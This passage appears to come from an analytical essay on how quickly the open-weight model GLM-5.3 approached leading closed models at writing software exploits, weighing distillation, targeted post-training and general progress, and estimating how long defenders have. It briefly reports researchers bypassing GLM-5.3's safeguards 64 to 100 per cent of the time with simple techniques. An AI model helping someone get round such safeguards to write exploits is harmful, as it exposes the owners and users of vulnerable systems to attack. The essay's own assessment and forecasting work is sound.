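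GLM-5.3 compares less well on broader measures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that it matches the level the best closed models had reached on Epoch AI's hacking index six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. Closed models had also improved. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3.

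So Millidge's prediction came true for writing exploits in less than half of the year he had allowed. His prediction is a doubtful match for hacking as a whole.

Being right about the date is only weak evidence for his theory, because anyone who added AISI's delay of four to seven months to April would have forecast August to November without any opinion on why models improve. A better test is his claim that the obstacle was training environments, not the size of the base model. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超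 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 is also fairly small. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, while Millidge guessed that Mythos Preview has 10 to 20 trillion. If his guess is about right, Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on exploits with a model 30 to 60 times smaller.

Falling computing costs can't account for this. At a rate of 3.6-fold a year, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 1.7 in five months. Even if Anthropic had finished its model several months before announcing it, the saving would be two- or threefold. Unless Z.ai spent nearly as much as Anthropic, it must have caught up mostly through better methods, better chosen training or copying.

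### Copied, targeted or simply catching up?

Accounts differ on how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated hacking model, and the model page calls the skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Both accounts could be accurate if security tasks were one part of a large programme of coding practice. Practice at finding flaws may also have improved the model's ability to exploit them, which is a different skill, more than Z.ai had planned. Exploit writing would then be a by-product of training for another security skill, which fits neither the demand view nor the usual by-product story neatly.

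Copying could mean distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. Mythos Preview would have been hard to distil, because only selected partners could use it. More recent Claude and GPT models could have supplied the most advanced skill, but Opus 4.6 can't have, since it scored zero on the 100 tasks where GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent.

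*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied, in one hacking evaluation. This earlier result suggests that Z.ai does more than imitate, because a model trained only to imitate another would not normally outperform it.

Z.ai could also have copied the idea of training on attacks without copying any data, as Millidge thought rivals could do. Its timing is consistent with that, but a company that sells coding models and reads hacking benchmarks could have thought of it on its own.

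Some of the progress was general. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at exploits. Yet hacking seems to have been catching up faster than other skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026. If Z.ai had only been following general progress, GLM-5.2 would probably lag closed models by about the same amount in both.

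The most likely explanation is that general progress and training on code gave GLM-5.2 part of the skill, and that GLM-5.3 gained the rest from post-training that included security practice. A score of 24.4 per cent gives a model plenty of successes to learn from. Because the weights of GLM-5.2 are public, an outside laboratory could test this explanation. It could train one copy on ordinary coding tasks and another on the same tasks plus security exercises, then measure how much of the gap to GLM-5.3 each copy closes.

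### From the skill to the harm

A model that can write exploits harms nobody until someone has access to it, wants to use it and gets past the defences. Each step can add anything from days to decades, so a forecast of when models will gain the skill gives, at best, the earliest date for harm.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety checks with selected partners. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but anyone with the weights can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3.

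The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he takes this as a reason not to ban open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but not much against a steady increase in attacks. An attacker who runs the model on his own computer leaves no record with its developer. If criminals used the model for five serious attacks a month and investigators traced one in five to it, there would still be more than a one in four chance that none had been traced by 6 October.

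The harm may also come later because many attacks won't be profitable until models are cheap to use. AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 a run with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure does apply here. At that rate, an attack that costs $50 in computing today would cost about $4 in a year.

Defenders can use the same months. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview before comparable models became available. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner repairs it and customers install the repair, which can take years for hospital equipment. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is addressed to all organisations,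 not only security specialists.

How long defenders have before rivals match the leader's dangerous capabilities depends on which view is right. If those capabilities depend on general progress, defenders have until rivals' base models are as good as the leader's, and governments could extend that time by restricting chips. On the by-product view, they have until rivals' coding models catch up. They have the least time if demand decides, because a rival that already has a good enough model needs only a reason to train it, and the leader's announcement gives it one. GLM-5.3 suggests that defenders should plan on having months for exploit writing.

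In biology, turning an AI's skill into harm depends mostly on intent and laboratory work, so the right forecast is a yearly risk rather than a single date. The specialists in the 2025 survey thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, would bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. If the risk stayed at 1.5 per cent, it would be the same in the first year as in any later one, and there would be an even chance of going 46 years without such an epidemic.
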